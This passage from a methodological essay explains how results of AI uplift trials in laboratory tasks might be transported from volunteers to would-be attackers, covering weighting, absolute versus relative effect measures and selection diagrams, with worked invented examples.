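The expression in brackets on the last line is the difference between the two arms among volunteers with traits x, so the result reads:

attackers' effect = Σₓ (trial effect at x) × P(X = x | D = 0)

The transport formula averages the trial effects at each value of x, weighted by that value's share among attackers. In the invented trial, x takes two values, with effects of 4 and 15 points, and half of attackers have each value, so the formula gives an average effect of 9.5 points.

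The only information the formula needs about attackers is their traits, so nobody has to watch an attacker use an AI system or find out whether his attack would have worked. Dahabreh and colleagues consider this an advantage of the method in medicine, where outcomes outside a trial can be unreliable or impossible to collect. With attackers there is hardly any alternative to the method. The traits must still come from a sample that represents the attackers in question.

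The formula produces a weighted average of the trial's group effects, so its result lies between the smallest and the largest. If the five conditions hold, someone who knew nothing about the attackers' experience could still conclude that their average uplift is between 4 and 15 points. The mix of traits matters only to the extent that uplift varies between groups. If volunteers with and without experience gained the same amount, the transported effect would equal the trial's average for any mix.

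### Weighting the volunteers

A researcher can reach the same number by weighting the volunteers to resemble the attackers. She pools the trial with a sample of attackers, estimates the odds at each x that a person in the pool is an attacker, and weights each volunteer in proportion to those odds.

Suppose the sample contains 100 attackers and 800 volunteers without laboratory experience, and 100 attackers and 200 volunteers with it. The odds of being an attacker are 1/8 among people without experience and 1/2 among people with it, so an experienced volunteer counts four times as much as an inexperienced one. Half of the volunteers in each experience group have AI access.

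| | Volunteers | Successes | Weight | Weighted volunteers | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI, no experience | 400 | 56 | 1/8 | 50 | 7 |
| With AI, experience | 100 | 45 | 1/2 | 50 | 22.5 |
| Without AI, no experience | 400 | 40 | 1/8 | 50 | 5 |
| Without AI, experience | 100 | 30 | 1/2 | 50 | 15 |

After weighting, 29.5 out of 100 succeed with AI and 20 out of 100 without it. The difference is 9.5 points, as before.

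The two methods agree because of Bayes' rule, which gives the share of attackers with traits x as

p(x) = P(X = x | D = 1) × [P(D = 0 | X = x) / P(D = 1 | X = x)] × [P(D = 1) / P(D = 0)]

The first factor is the share of volunteers with traits x, and the middle factor is the odds of being an attacker given x. Replacing p(x) with this product in the transport formula turns an average over attackers into a weighted average over volunteers. The last factor is the same for everyone, so it drops out when the researcher divides by the total weight.

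This cancellation is useful because nobody knows how many attackers there are. A sample of 2,000 attackers instead of 200 would make every weight ten times larger and leave the answer at 9.5. Colnet and colleagues derive the weighting for this design, in which researchers collect the trial and target samples separately. When the probability of treatment differs between people, researchers must also divide each person's weight by the probability of that person being assigned to the arm they were in.

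With one trait that takes two values, a table is enough. With a dozen traits, most combinations occur once or never in a trial, so researchers need a statistical model. They can model success given the traits and average the model's predictions over the attackers, or model the odds and use them to weight the volunteers. Dahabreh and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations. In one setting, with 200 participants and 1,800 people outside the trial, the true effect was just under 1 and the trial average overestimated it by 0.77. Modelling the outcome removed this bias. Weighting removed nearly all of it, but the weighted estimate had about 15 times the variance of the outcome model's. The simulations favoured both methods because each model had the correct form. In practice one of the models may well be wrong, so Dahabreh and colleagues prefer "doubly robust" estimators, which combine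 the two and, in large samples, need only one of them to be right.

Transporting an effect makes the estimate less precise, even without any modelling. In the invented trial, the standard error rises from about 2.4 points for the volunteers' average to about 3.6 points for the transported effect, because half the weight now falls on only 200 experienced volunteers. Real trials have been smaller. The Active Site trial had nine completions of the core tasks among 153 people, far too few to estimate uplift separately for people with different backgrounds. Even if the transport formula were correct for that trial, its output would be mostly noise.

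### Why the data cannot verify exchangeability

More volunteers would reduce the noise, but the trial's results would still be compatible with any uplift among attackers, as in the earlier six-person table. Data on attackers' traits do not change this. Suppose attackers without experience gain nothing and those with experience gain 5 points, for an average of 2.5. The trial and the attacker sample would look the same as before, and a researcher would still calculate 9.5.

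Checking the assumption requires results from the target population, which are sometimes available in medicine. Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues used a hepatitis C drug trial run at ten research centres. They treated the largest centre, with 202 patients, as the target and hid its results. From the 772 patients at the other nine centres, they estimated that the drug would lower platelet counts at the target centre by 43.7 or 42.4 units, depending on the method. The target centre's own randomized patients showed a reduction of 45.7, so transport can work. Predictions from single centres were less reliable, ranging from 29.9 to 63.5 with outcome modelling, although small samples and imperfect models may account for much of that spread. The test was also limited to centres treating patients with the same disease under the same protocol.

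Researchers cannot check a transported estimate against the results of randomized attackers, but they could make a weaker check by comparing several uplift trials. If volunteers in every trial are exchangeable with the same attackers, then volunteers with the same X should show the same uplift in every trial. If novices gained 4 points in one trial and 12 in another, and chance could not explain the gap, at least one of the trials would violate one of the conditions. But agreement between trials would prove little, as Dahabreh and colleagues say of medical trials. Every uplift trial recruits people who consented to take part in research, so the trials could agree even if their volunteers all differed from attackers in the same way.

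The most obvious difference between the groups, the intent to cause harm, cannot go into X because presumably no volunteer has it, so positivity of participation would fail. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to assume that intent makes no difference to average uplift among people with the same measured traits. A decent argument for this assumption is that cells grow or die regardless of why someone is culturing them. The argument is weaker if people with that intent also tend to differ in patience, caution or obsessiveness, and X leaves those traits out.

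### Matching on demographics

In medicine, researchers often understand what drives the outcome well enough to choose X. Dahabreh and colleagues transported a trial of heart surgery to 955 eligible patients who had declined to be randomized. They adjusted for age, angina, past heart attacks and four measurements of the heart and its arteries. In the trial, surgery lowered the ten-year risk of death by 3.0 percentage points. Among the patients who had declined, the estimates ranged from 1.3 to 1.9 points, depending on the method. All the confidence intervals included zero. The two groups of patients were similar to begin with, and the study had taken the same clinical measurements from both.

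Uplift researchers can measure their volunteers just as thoroughly. Several people interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, recommended collecting data on participants' education, relevant scientific background, experience with AI, and cognitive or behavioural features. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* calls a truly representative group of participants "probably impossible" and advises recording as much about each one as ethics rules permit.

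Such records help show how the volunteers differ from a hypothetical attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns, for instance, that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with security clearances may know more about the field. But researchers can use a trait in the transport formula only if they also know how common it is among attackers. Colnet and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where separately collected datasets seldom contain the same variables and analysts usually use only those that appear in both. Court files and news reports might give attackers' age, sex, education and occupation, but probably not their scores on a test of laboratory skill.

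Matching on the remaining traits may do little to correct the estimate. Suppose every volunteer and every attacker in the invented trial is a 25-year-old male graduate. The groups then match on age, sex and education, so adjusting for those traits leaves the estimate at 6.2 points. The attackers' uplift is still 9.5 points, because half of them have laboratory experience and only a fifth of the volunteers do.

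Evidence from psychology suggests that adjusting for measured traits is often not enough for exchangeability. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same experiments. They used the result at one site to predict the result at another, adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. If those traits had been enough, the prediction intervals would have contained the second site's result about as often as their stated confidence level, but they contained it less often. Laboratories in both projects tried to follow a common procedure closely, and in one project the organizers chose sites where they expected the original finding to hold. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in measured traits explained less than 10%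 of the discrepancies between sites.

Even if such errors average zero over many pairs of sites, they can still be large for each pair, as Jin and colleagues point out. A claim about attackers concerns a single target, so averaging across pairs does not reduce its error.

Jin and colleagues put both kinds of difference on a standardized scale and found that the part the measured traits left unexplained was often smaller than the difference in the measured traits themselves. Researchers could then use the differences they can see to put an upper limit on those they cannot. But Jin and colleagues restrict this finding to sites that differ through many small, haphazard influences, and they say it may not apply when the method of recruitment changes, as it does between a study of university students and one of middle-aged people. Going from paid student volunteers to people planning an attack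 is a much bigger change.

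## Choosing between absolute and relative measures of uplift

The transport formula assumes that volunteers and attackers with the same measured traits gain the same number of percentage points from AI. Researchers often publish uplift as a ratio instead, such as "1.4-fold", and a reader who applies that figure to attackers assumes that the ratio is the same for both groups. The two assumptions can give very different predictions from the same trial.

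### An effect can be constant on one scale and vary on another

In the earlier example of steady and unsteady hands, AI added 4 points to both groups' success rates but multiplied them by different factors. Whether steadiness modifies the effect of AI therefore depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio.

The relative effect can also stay the same while the absolute effect differs. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) describes a treatment for high blood pressure that cut the risk of stroke by 40% in patients at moderate risk and in those at mild risk. Without treatment, about 200 in 1,000 moderate-risk patients and 15 in 1,000 mild-risk patients would have had a stroke within five years. The treatment therefore prevented 80 strokes per 1,000 people in the moderate-risk group and 6 in the mild-risk group.

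Absolute and relative uplift can rarely both be the same in two groups. If the groups succeed at rates b and c without AI, and AI multiplies both rates by r, the rates rise by b(r − 1) and c(r − 1). These increases are equal only if AI has no effect (r = 1) or the groups succeed at the same rate without it (b = c). *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson, 2022) concludes that researchers should treat equal differences and equal ratios as largely incompatible assumptions, and choose between them case by case.

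In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues tested whether biology experience, nonverbal reasoning or experience with language models changed AI's effect in the cell culture task, and found no evidence that they did. A trial of 153 people could easily miss such a difference. The subgroup results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) with and without AI. Overall success in that task was 55.3% without AI and 68.8% with it, an odds ratio of about 1.8. If that ratio applied to everyone, AI would add 11 percentage points for a person with a 20% chance of success without AI, but only 4 for someone with a 90% chance.

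### One trial, four predictions

Suppose volunteers succeed 5% of the time without AI and 7% with it, and attackers would succeed 40% of the time without it. To predict the attackers' success with AI help, a researcher has to assume that something about AI's effect is the same in both groups.

| What both groups share | Value among volunteers | Attackers' success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 7% − 5% = 2 points | 40% + 2 points = 42% |
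| Risk ratio | 7% ÷ 5% = 1.4 | 40% × 1.4 = 56% |
| Odds ratio | (7/93) ÷ (5/95) ≈ 1.43 | Odds: (40/60) × 1.43 ≈ 0.953. Rate: 0.953 ÷ 1.953 ≈ 48.8% |
| Share of failures that AI turns into successes | 2 ÷ 95 ≈ 2.1% | 40% + 2.1% of 60% ≈ 41.3% |

The attackers' uplift is 1.3 percentage points by one calculation and 16 by another. A larger trial would not show which is right, because the example already treats the volunteers' success rates as exact.

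*Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022), a commentary on the biostatistician of that name, discusses two known faults of the risk ratio. The ratio can predict impossible rates. If attackers succeeded 80% of the time without AI, it would predict that they succeed 112% of the time with it. The prediction also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. The volunteers' failure rate falls from 95% to 93%, a ratio of about 0.979. Multiplying the attackers' 60% failure rate by 0.979 gives 58.7%, so 41.3% succeed, as in the last row of the table. Someone who assumes a constant relative effect could therefore defend a success rate of either 56% or 41.3%.

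The choice of scale matters less when attackers and volunteers have similar baselines (success rates without AI). If attackers' baseline is 6%, all four predictions of their success rate with AI lie between 7.9% and 8.4%. If attackers have a lower baseline than volunteers, a constant risk ratio predicts a smaller uplift than a constant share of failures, reversing the order. At a baseline of 1%, for example, the ratio predicts a success rate of 1.4% and the share of failures predicts 3.1%.

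### Equal relative effects and the attackers' baseline

Many clinical researchers expect ratios to carry over between populations better than differences do, as Wang, Levis and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference under transportability assumptions for conditional relative effect measures*, report. In the notation used here, the formal version of that belief says that for every x found among attackers,

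E[Y¹ | X = x, D = 1] / E[Y⁰ | X = x, D = 1] = E[Y¹ | X = x, D = 0] / E[Y⁰ | X = x, D = 0]

with neither denominator equal to zero. The two groups may have different baselines at the same x, for instance because a supervised laboratory helps volunteers whether or not they have AI.

Dahabreh and colleagues show what this condition identifies when it replaces exchangeability between volunteers and attackers and the other standard conditions still hold. Let r(x) be the risk ratio among volunteers with traits x, b(x) the success rate without AI among attackers with those traits, and p(x) the share of attackers who have them. Attackers with traits x then succeed at a rate of r(x) × b(x) with AI. Averaging over x and subtracting the average baseline gives

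attackers' uplift = Σₓ (r(x) − 1) × b(x) × p(x)

In the invented trial of the previous section, the risk ratio is 1.4 for volunteers without laboratory experience and 1.5 for those with it, and half of the attackers have experience. If attackers have the same baselines as volunteers, 10% and 30%, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 9.5 points, which matches the earlier answer. If the attackers' baselines are twice as high (20% and 60%), it gives 19 points, while the formula based on differences still gives 9.5.

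A researcher who transports a ratio therefore needs b(x), which the difference formula does not use. Boughdiri and colleagues extend the method to other measures, including the odds ratio, and the extended method also requires outcomes without treatment in the target population. In their simulations, methods that ignored the target population's baseline worked for the risk difference but failed for the risk ratio and the odds ratio.

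In medicine, the baseline may be easy to get. If a new drug is not yet on sale, patients outside the trial all receive the old treatment, and their records show the baseline. Attackers' records are harder to use this way because many attackers already use AI. Dahabreh and colleagues allow for a population in which only some people receive the new treatment, but they then have to assume that those who go without it show how comparable people who receive it would have done without it. That assumption is doubtful when attackers choose for themselves whether to use AI. Records from before chatbots existed avoid this problem, but they seldom show how the attackers would have done on a trial's laboratory task.

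Even volunteers' baselines are hard to predict. For the core tasks in the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues had planned for a baseline of 18.8%, and a separate survey of experts and practised forecasters predicted 12.0%, but the actual figure was 6.6%. With a risk ratio of 1.4, these baselines imply uplifts of 7.5, 4.8 and 2.6 percentage points. In cell culture, however, volunteers without AI did much better than expected.

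Nobody learns attackers' true baseline success rate, even afterwards. If it could be anywhere from 1% to 40%, a risk ratio of 1.4 implies an uplift of anywhere from 0.4 to 16 percentage points. If we instead assume that AI turns a constant share of failures into successes, the estimated uplift is much less sensitive to the baseline. Over the same range, it only falls from 2.1 points to 1.3.

### Letting the mechanism choose the scale

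One trial's data cannot show which measure is constant across populations, so some statisticians start from how the treatment works. Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, use an imaginary trial of Russian roulette in Los Angeles. Among people made to play, 17.5% die, compared with 1% of the others. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die. If New Yorkers were made to play, the revolver would kill one in six of those who would otherwise survive, just as it did in Los Angeles. The death rate would be 5% + 95%/6, or about 20.8%, whereas a constant risk ratio would predict 87.5%, which is far too high.

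AI would work like the revolver if it made some attempts succeed that would otherwise fail, whatever the cause of failure. The constant would then be the share of would-be failures that AI turns into successes, and the prediction for the attackers in the example would be 41.3%. This calculation assumes that this share is the same in both groups and that AI never turns a would-be success into a failure.

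*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) argues that this scale usually suits treatments that make an outcome more common. Its example is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in people who take penicillin. A few genes, which researchers could hope to identify, might make penicillin enough to trigger it. For the risk ratio to naturally stay constant instead, not taking penicillin would have to protect some people from anaphylaxis due to every other cause, which is hardly credible. Since AI is supposed to make success more common, this rule would favour the 41.3%.

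The rule fits laboratory work less well. Lacking AI can be enough to ensure failure, because a person who cannot find a workable method without it will fail however skilled he is at the bench. Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest that evolution explains why the corresponding pattern is rare with drugs, but that explanation does not apply to tasks that are hard to do without a chatbot. They also accept that more than one mechanism usually operates, and they offer their preferred scale as a default.

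Suppose success requires both a workable method and sound bench work, and that having one is unrelated to having the other. Suppose also that AI does not improve bench work but gives a workable method to 40% of the people who would otherwise lack one.

| | Sound bench work | Workable method, without AI → with AI | Success, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10% | 50% → 70% | 5% → 7% |
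| Attackers with much better bench skills | 80% | 50% → 70% | 40% → 56% |
| Attackers with better bench skills and more knowledge | 50% | 80% → 88% | 40% → 44% |

Here AI removes one cause of failure but not the other. If attackers differ from volunteers only in bench skill, that skill cancels out of the ratio, and AI multiplies success by 1.4 in both groups. If many attackers already know a workable method, their baseline can be the same 40% while their ratio is only 1.1. Their success rate with AI is then 44%, which none of the four calculations above predicts. Predicting attackers' success with AI therefore requires knowing why their baseline is higher than the volunteers', as well as the baseline itself.

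Cinelli and Pearl give a related warning that their own method can fail when the treatment cannot affect some causes of the bad outcome. In the table above, AI turns 2.1% of the volunteers' failures into successes, compared with about 27% for attackers with much better bench skills. The volunteers' figure is lower because most of their failures happen at the bench, where AI doesn't help.

AI can also ruin an attempt with bad advice, which the models in the Active Site trial often gave. If AI rescues the same share of failures and ruins the same share of successes in both groups, and both shares are unknown, Cinelli and Pearl's formula puts the attackers' success rate with AI between 4.4% and 41.3%. The lower figure applies if AI ruins every success and rescues 7 in 95 failures, which would still raise the volunteers' success rate from 5% to 7%. Under these assumptions, the trial result is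 compatible with AI making the attackers much less successful.

Colnet and colleagues prefer the risk difference for carrying trial results over to another population. They show that it generally requires adjusting only for traits that change the treatment's effect in percentage points, whereas other measures usually require adjusting for all the traits that predict the outcome and differ between the groups. But they acknowledge that for yes-or-no outcomes, the effect can be separated from the baseline only over part of the range, since someone with a 99% chance of success can't gain 2 points. The risk difference also helps little in the two-part example, because bench skill changes the uplift in points, so researchers would still have to measure it.

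The odds ratio has the weakest mechanistic justification. Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that matching groups on whatever determines people's response to treatment guarantees equal odds ratios only if it also makes every other measure equal. A population's odds ratio can also lie outside the range of its subgroups' odds ratios. Colnet and colleagues give an invented example in which the odds ratio is about 0.17 among both women and men, but 0.26 for everyone together.

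### Applying a "1.4-fold" uplift to attackers

To multiply attackers' success by the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task, an analyst would need a baseline for attackers on comparable tasks and a reason to expect the same ratio for them as for the volunteers. A good reason would be evidence that attackers differ from the volunteers only in ways that AI does not affect, such as bench skill, and that AI helps both groups equally with everything else. The volunteers' chat records offer some evidence that AI addresses only certain causes of failure. Volunteers got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get correct advice on cloning, and both arms rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The records do not show whether attackers differ from volunteers mainly in bench skill or in knowledge.

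The statistical model behind the 1.42 is a logistic regression, which also does not assume a constant risk ratio. In this model, an effect of a given size multiplies the odds, so the risk ratio is smaller where success is more common. In the four-way example, an odds ratio of 1.43 means a 1.4-fold increase at a baseline of 5% but a 1.22-fold increase at 40%. The top of the published interval, 2.62, would turn a 40% baseline into an impossible 105%. It is also not a safe upper limit for attackers with low baselines. If AI turns 2.1% of failures into successes in both groups, the success rate rises 1.4-fold for volunteers who start at 5% and threefold for attackers who start at 1%.

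Trials with different kinds of volunteers could help choose the scale. Cinelli and Pearl tried this with three trials of vitamin A and child mortality. Using a trial in Aceh, Indonesia, they predicted that 96.7% of treated children in West Java would survive, compared with 95.4% of untreated ones. The actual figure for treated children was 96.8%. A constant ratio of survival rates would have predicted 95.7%, which is further off but still just inside their 95% credible interval, so the test favours their mechanism only weakly.

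A developer could likewise give the same task to novices and to trained biologists. If AI raised success from 5% to 7% among the novices and from 40% to 56% among the biologists, and chance could not explain the pattern, then AI could not be turning the same shares of attempts from failure to success, and from success to failure, in both groups. The risk ratio, which is 1.4 in both, would be a better candidate to carry over, at least to attackers who differ from novices in the way that the biologists do. If the attackers' baseline probably lies between the two groups' baselines, the choice of scale matters less, because the researcher can interpolate between two measured effects.

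## Selection diagrams for an uplift trial

Whichever scale a researcher uses, she has to decide which traits to adjust for. Exchangeability between volunteers and attackers is hard to judge directly, because few people have reliable intuitions about average potential outcomes. With a causal graph, she can instead make several smaller judgements, such as whether motivation affects success and whether attackers are more motivated than volunteers, and then apply fixed rules to work out what they imply. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) extended these graphs in *External Validity* to cover carrying experimental results from one population to another.

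### Arrows, paths and do(A)

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. A simple graph of an uplift trial might have these arrows:

- AI access → success
- AI access → hours worked
- skill → success
- motivation → success
- motivation → hours worked
- hours worked → success

An arrow means that a direct effect, of any size or sign, may exist. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim. This graph has no arrow from motivation to skill, for example, so it assumes that motivated people do not acquire more skill. It also assumes that no trait outside the graph affects two of the variables in it.

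Outside a trial, people choose whether to use AI, so skill and motivation may have arrows into AI access. The notation do(a) means setting A to the value a by intervention, which erases every arrow into AI access and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The trial's lottery has the same effect, so nothing in the list points to AI access. P(y | do(a)) is the chance of result y if everyone had A = a. When y is success, this chance equals the average of Yᵃ.

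A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are statistically independent. The path AI access → hours worked → success is open, but a researcher can block it by comparing only people who worked the same hours. The path hours worked ← motivation → success is also open, and comparing only equally motivated people blocks it.

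The rule reverses at a collider, a variable where two arrows meet, such as hours worked in AI access → hours worked ← motivation. This path starts out blocked, because the lottery assigns AI access without regard to motivation. Comparing people who worked the same hours opens it. If AI keeps people working longer, someone who worked long hours without it was probably unusually motivated, whereas someone who did so with AI may not have been.

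### Where volunteers and attackers may differ

A selection diagram adds nodes labelled S to the graph. Each one points to a variable whose mechanism may differ between volunteers and attackers. A variable's mechanism is the way its causes, including those outside the graph, determine its value.

| Selection node | What may differ |
|---|---|
| S → skill | Attackers may be more or less skilled than volunteers. |
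| S → motivation | Attackers may be more or less motivated. |
| S → hours worked | With the same motivation and AI access, attackers may work longer or shorter hours, perhaps because they also have a job. |
| S → success | With the same AI access, skill, motivation and hours, attackers may succeed more or less often, perhaps because their equipment is worse. |
| S → AI access | Attackers choose whether to use AI, whereas a lottery decides for volunteers. |

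Pearl and Bareinboim show that a selection node pointing only at the treatment doesn't prevent trial results from carrying over, because do(a) removes the arrow. A researcher still needs a sample of all attackers, rather than only those who use AI, for the reasons Chiu and Dahabreh gave.

Drawing a selection node on a variable only allows for a difference between volunteers and attackers, whereas leaving one out assumes that the two groups share a mechanism. If every variable had a node, the trial would carry no information about attackers, so any conclusion about them depends on leaving some nodes out. Omitting S → success assumes that an attacker and a volunteer with the same AI access, skill, motivation and hours have the same chance of success. A good sample of attackers could show that the diagram needs a node on skill, but only attackers' results could show that it needs one on success.

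### The separation criterion

Let Z be a set of measured traits that people have before anyone assigns AI access. Pearl and Bareinboim's criterion is that Z suffices if holding Z and A fixed blocks every path from the selection nodes to success, once the arrows into A are gone. They call such a set S-admissible. With a star for attackers, the success rate then follows from

P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | do(a), z) × P*(z)

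Using the formula once with AI and once without, and then subtracting, gives the transport formula derived earlier. The derivation is similar too, but two of its steps now rest on the graph:

- P*(y | do(a), z) = P(y | do(a), z). With every path from S to success blocked, knowing whether a person is a volunteer or an attacker adds nothing to knowing z and a.
- P*(z | do(a)) = P*(z). AI access cannot change a trait that people already had.

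Colnet and colleagues point out that, for traits fixed before treatment, S-admissibility is equivalent to an exchangeability condition from the potential-outcomes literature, which requires each potential outcome to be independent of group membership given the traits. A researcher can therefore use S-admissibility to derive exchangeability from claims about causes instead of asserting it.

### When only measured skill differs

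Suppose the diagram has a single selection node, S → skill, and researchers have measured skill in both groups. The only path from S to success is S → skill → success, and holding skill fixed blocks it, so the effect is transportable. Researchers don't need to measure motivation, even if it affects success and changes how much AI helps, because its distribution is the same in both groups. The earlier calculation that turned 6.2 points among volunteers into 9.5 among attackers fits this diagram, with laboratory experience as the measure of skill.

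The conclusion depends on there being no arrow from motivation to skill. Suppose volunteers learned their laboratory skills in a required degree course, while attackers taught themselves at home. Attackers would then tend to be more motivated than equally skilled volunteers, even if the two groups were equally motivated overall. Skill becomes a collider on the path S → skill ← motivation → success, so holding skill fixed opens that path. If skill is not held fixed, the path S → skill → success stays open. With motivation unmeasured, no set of traits satisfies the criterion, even though skill is still the only variable with a selection node.

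Using a stand-in for skill can also mislead. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of applying a Los Angeles trial to New York when researchers have recorded people's language skills but not their age, which shapes their response to treatment. In an uplift trial, researchers might record science degrees instead of skill. Suppose AI adds 10 points for skilled people and 2 for everyone else, and half of the volunteers are skilled, so the average uplift is 6 points. Having a degree doesn't itself affect uplift, but 80% of skilled volunteers have one, compared with 20% of the others. Volunteers with degrees therefore gain 8.4 points on average, and those without gain 3.6.

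Researchers then learn that only 26% of attackers have a science degree. Reweighting the volunteers to match gives 0.26 × 8.4 + 0.74 × 3.6, or about 4.8 points. Here are two possible reasons for the 26%:

| | Attackers who are skilled | Degree holders among skilled attackers | Degree holders among other attackers | Attackers' true uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are less skilled (S → skill) | 10% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 points |
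| Attackers are as skilled but get fewer degrees (S → degree) | 50% | 40% | 12% | 6 points |

The adjusted estimate is wrong in both cases. If attackers get fewer degrees but are just as skilled, the researcher should have used the unadjusted average, because degree is a collider on S → degree ← skill → success and adjusting for it opens the path. If attackers are less skilled, neither estimate is right, since holding degrees fixed does not block S → skill → success. The trial and the attackers' records look the same either way, so the researcher has to know why attackers have fewer degrees before she can decide how to handle the difference.

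### When unmeasured motivation also differs

Adding S → motivation creates two more paths, S → motivation → success and S → motivation → hours worked → success. Both remain open when skill is held fixed. Holding motivation fixed would block them, but nobody has measured it, so the effect is not transportable from these data.

The same average uplift in a trial can go with different uplifts for attackers, even if attackers and volunteers are equally skilled. Suppose that, at a given skill level, AI adds 10 points for highly motivated people and 2 for the rest. If a quarter of the volunteers are highly motivated, the trial finds an average uplift of 4 points. Attackers gain 8 points on average if three quarters of them are highly motivated, and 2 if none are. The trial would also find 4 points if AI added 4 for everyone, and attackers would then gain 4 however motivated they were.

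A motivation questionnaire in the trial would help tell them apart, but the formula would also require the distribution of motivation among attackers. The questionnaire score would be another stand-in. If volunteers exaggerate their enthusiasm to get a place in the trial, the same score could correspond to different levels of motivation in the two groups.

### When a selection node points at success

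The arrow S → success has no trait in the middle, so no adjustment can block it. A researcher who draws it assumes that something unspecified about attackers or their circumstances changes their chance of success. The trial alone is then not enough to determine how much AI helps them.

Naming the difference may help her. If attackers have worse equipment, she can add equipment to the diagram and replace S → success with S → equipment → success. Adjusting for equipment would then block the path. But the trial would have to include people with equipment as bad as the attackers', and the Active Site volunteers all worked in the same laboratory. Adding equipment to the diagram would therefore replace an exchangeability problem with a positivity problem, which a new trial could at least address.

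The alternative is to study attackers directly. Comparing those who use AI with those who don't would reveal its effect without a trial if their reasons for using it were unrelated to their chance of success, but ability probably influences both AI use and success. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove that when a hidden trait affects both treatment and outcome and a selection node points at the outcome, the result under treatment is not transportable. This holds even with complete records of who in the target population took the treatment and what their outcomes were.

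### Hours worked

AI access may itself change how long people work. It could keep a discouraged person going, or persuade him to stop because he wrongly thinks he has finished. Suppose attackers' hours also respond differently to AI than volunteers' hours do, so the diagram includes S → hours worked. The ordinary formula no longer applies to hours, because it assumes that AI cannot change the variable in question. The correct version, with h for hours, is

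P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_h P(y | do(a), h) × P*(h | do(a))

It predicts attackers' success with AI from the hours they would work with AI, and their success without AI from the hours they would work without it. If no hidden trait affects both whether attackers use AI and how many hours they work, P*(h | do(a)) equals P*(h | a), the distribution of hours observed among attackers who have or lack AI.

For the moment, suppose that motivation affects success only through hours. In this invented example everyone works either short or long hours.

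| | Success after short hours | Success after long hours | Volunteers working long hours | Attackers working long hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| With AI | 6% | 16% | 60% | 90% |

The volunteers' success rate rises from 7% to 12%, an uplift of 5 points. For attackers, the formula gives a rise from 8.8% to 15%, or 6.2 points. If half of the attackers use AI, 85% of all attackers work long hours. Applying that 85% to both arms would give an uplift of 5.4 points, because it would leave out the part of AI's effect that comes from longer hours.

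The formula requires more than a profile of attackers. It requires the hours worked by attackers who use AI and, separately, by those who do not. Chat logs might give a rough idea of how long AI users work, but attackers without AI leave no such logs. The comparison would also be misleading if, for example, impatient attackers were both quicker to turn to AI and quicker to give up. Bareinboim and Pearl's results show that transport is impossible in that situation, even though no selection node points at success. Pearl and Bareinboim mention the remedy of running a second experiment in the target population that measures only how treatment changes the intermediate variable. With attackers, that would mean randomizing their access to AI, which transporting the trial results was meant to avoid.

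The formula also fails if motivation affects success directly as well as through hours, as in the original graph. Hours worked is then a collider on the path S → hours worked ← motivation → success, and comparing people with the same hours opens that path. The same table could arise even if hours had no effect on success. Suppose half of each group is highly motivated. AI raises success from 10% to 18% among the highly motivated and from 4% to 6% among the rest, however long they work. Highly motivated people always work long hours. The other volunteers all work short hours without AI, but a fifth of them work long hours with it.

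In the AI arm, five of every six volunteers who work long hours are then highly motivated, so that group's success rate is (5 × 18% + 6%) / 6 = 16%, as in the table. Attackers have more spare time, so 60% of the less motivated ones work long hours without AI and 80% do with it, which reproduces the table's last column. Their true uplift is 5 points, the same as the volunteers', but the formula still gives 6.2 because it attributes to long hours some of the success that motivation produced.

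Measuring motivation would solve the problem in principle, since holding both motivation and hours fixed blocks the path. The researcher would then need to know how motivation and hours are jointly distributed among attackers, with and without AI.

### What the completeness results prove

When no set of traits satisfies the separation criterion, another formula may still work, as the one for hours shows. Bareinboim and Pearl give an algorithm and prove that, for any selection diagram, it returns a correct transport formula if one exists and otherwise reports that none does. They also prove that the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do, is enough, together with ordinary probability, to derive every transport formula that a diagram permits.

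They prove that no formula exists by constructing two models that fit the diagram and agree on all the available data but give different answers for the target population. The two explanations of the hours table are such a pair for a researcher who has only the trial data and attackers' hours. She would need another kind of data or a further assumption to tell whether the attackers' uplift is 6.2 points or 5.

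The theorems assume that researchers have observations of every measured variable in the target population, including outcomes. For attackers, these observations are mostly missing. If the algorithm finds that no formula exists, that result still holds when researchers have less data. But a formula it returns may be useless, because it can require attackers' success rates.

The results also hold only if the diagram is right. Bareinboim and Pearl state that their analysis assumes enough knowledge of both populations to draw it. If a researcher wrongly leaves out S → success, the algorithm will give her a formula that is provably correct for her diagram but wrong about attackers. Bareinboim and Pearl note that other algorithms can sometimes help infer a diagram from data, but these would need good data on attackers too. The basic definition also assumes that the same arrows exist in both populations.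 If, for example, fear of arrest affects hours only among attackers, Bareinboim and Pearl advise adding the selection nodes to the target population's graph.

### Transporting uplift without success rates

The separation criterion concerns success rates with and without AI and assumes nothing about how causes combine. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a "worst case analysis", in which any variable might change the effect of any other. They add that assuming some causes do not interact can justify transport where the diagram alone does not.

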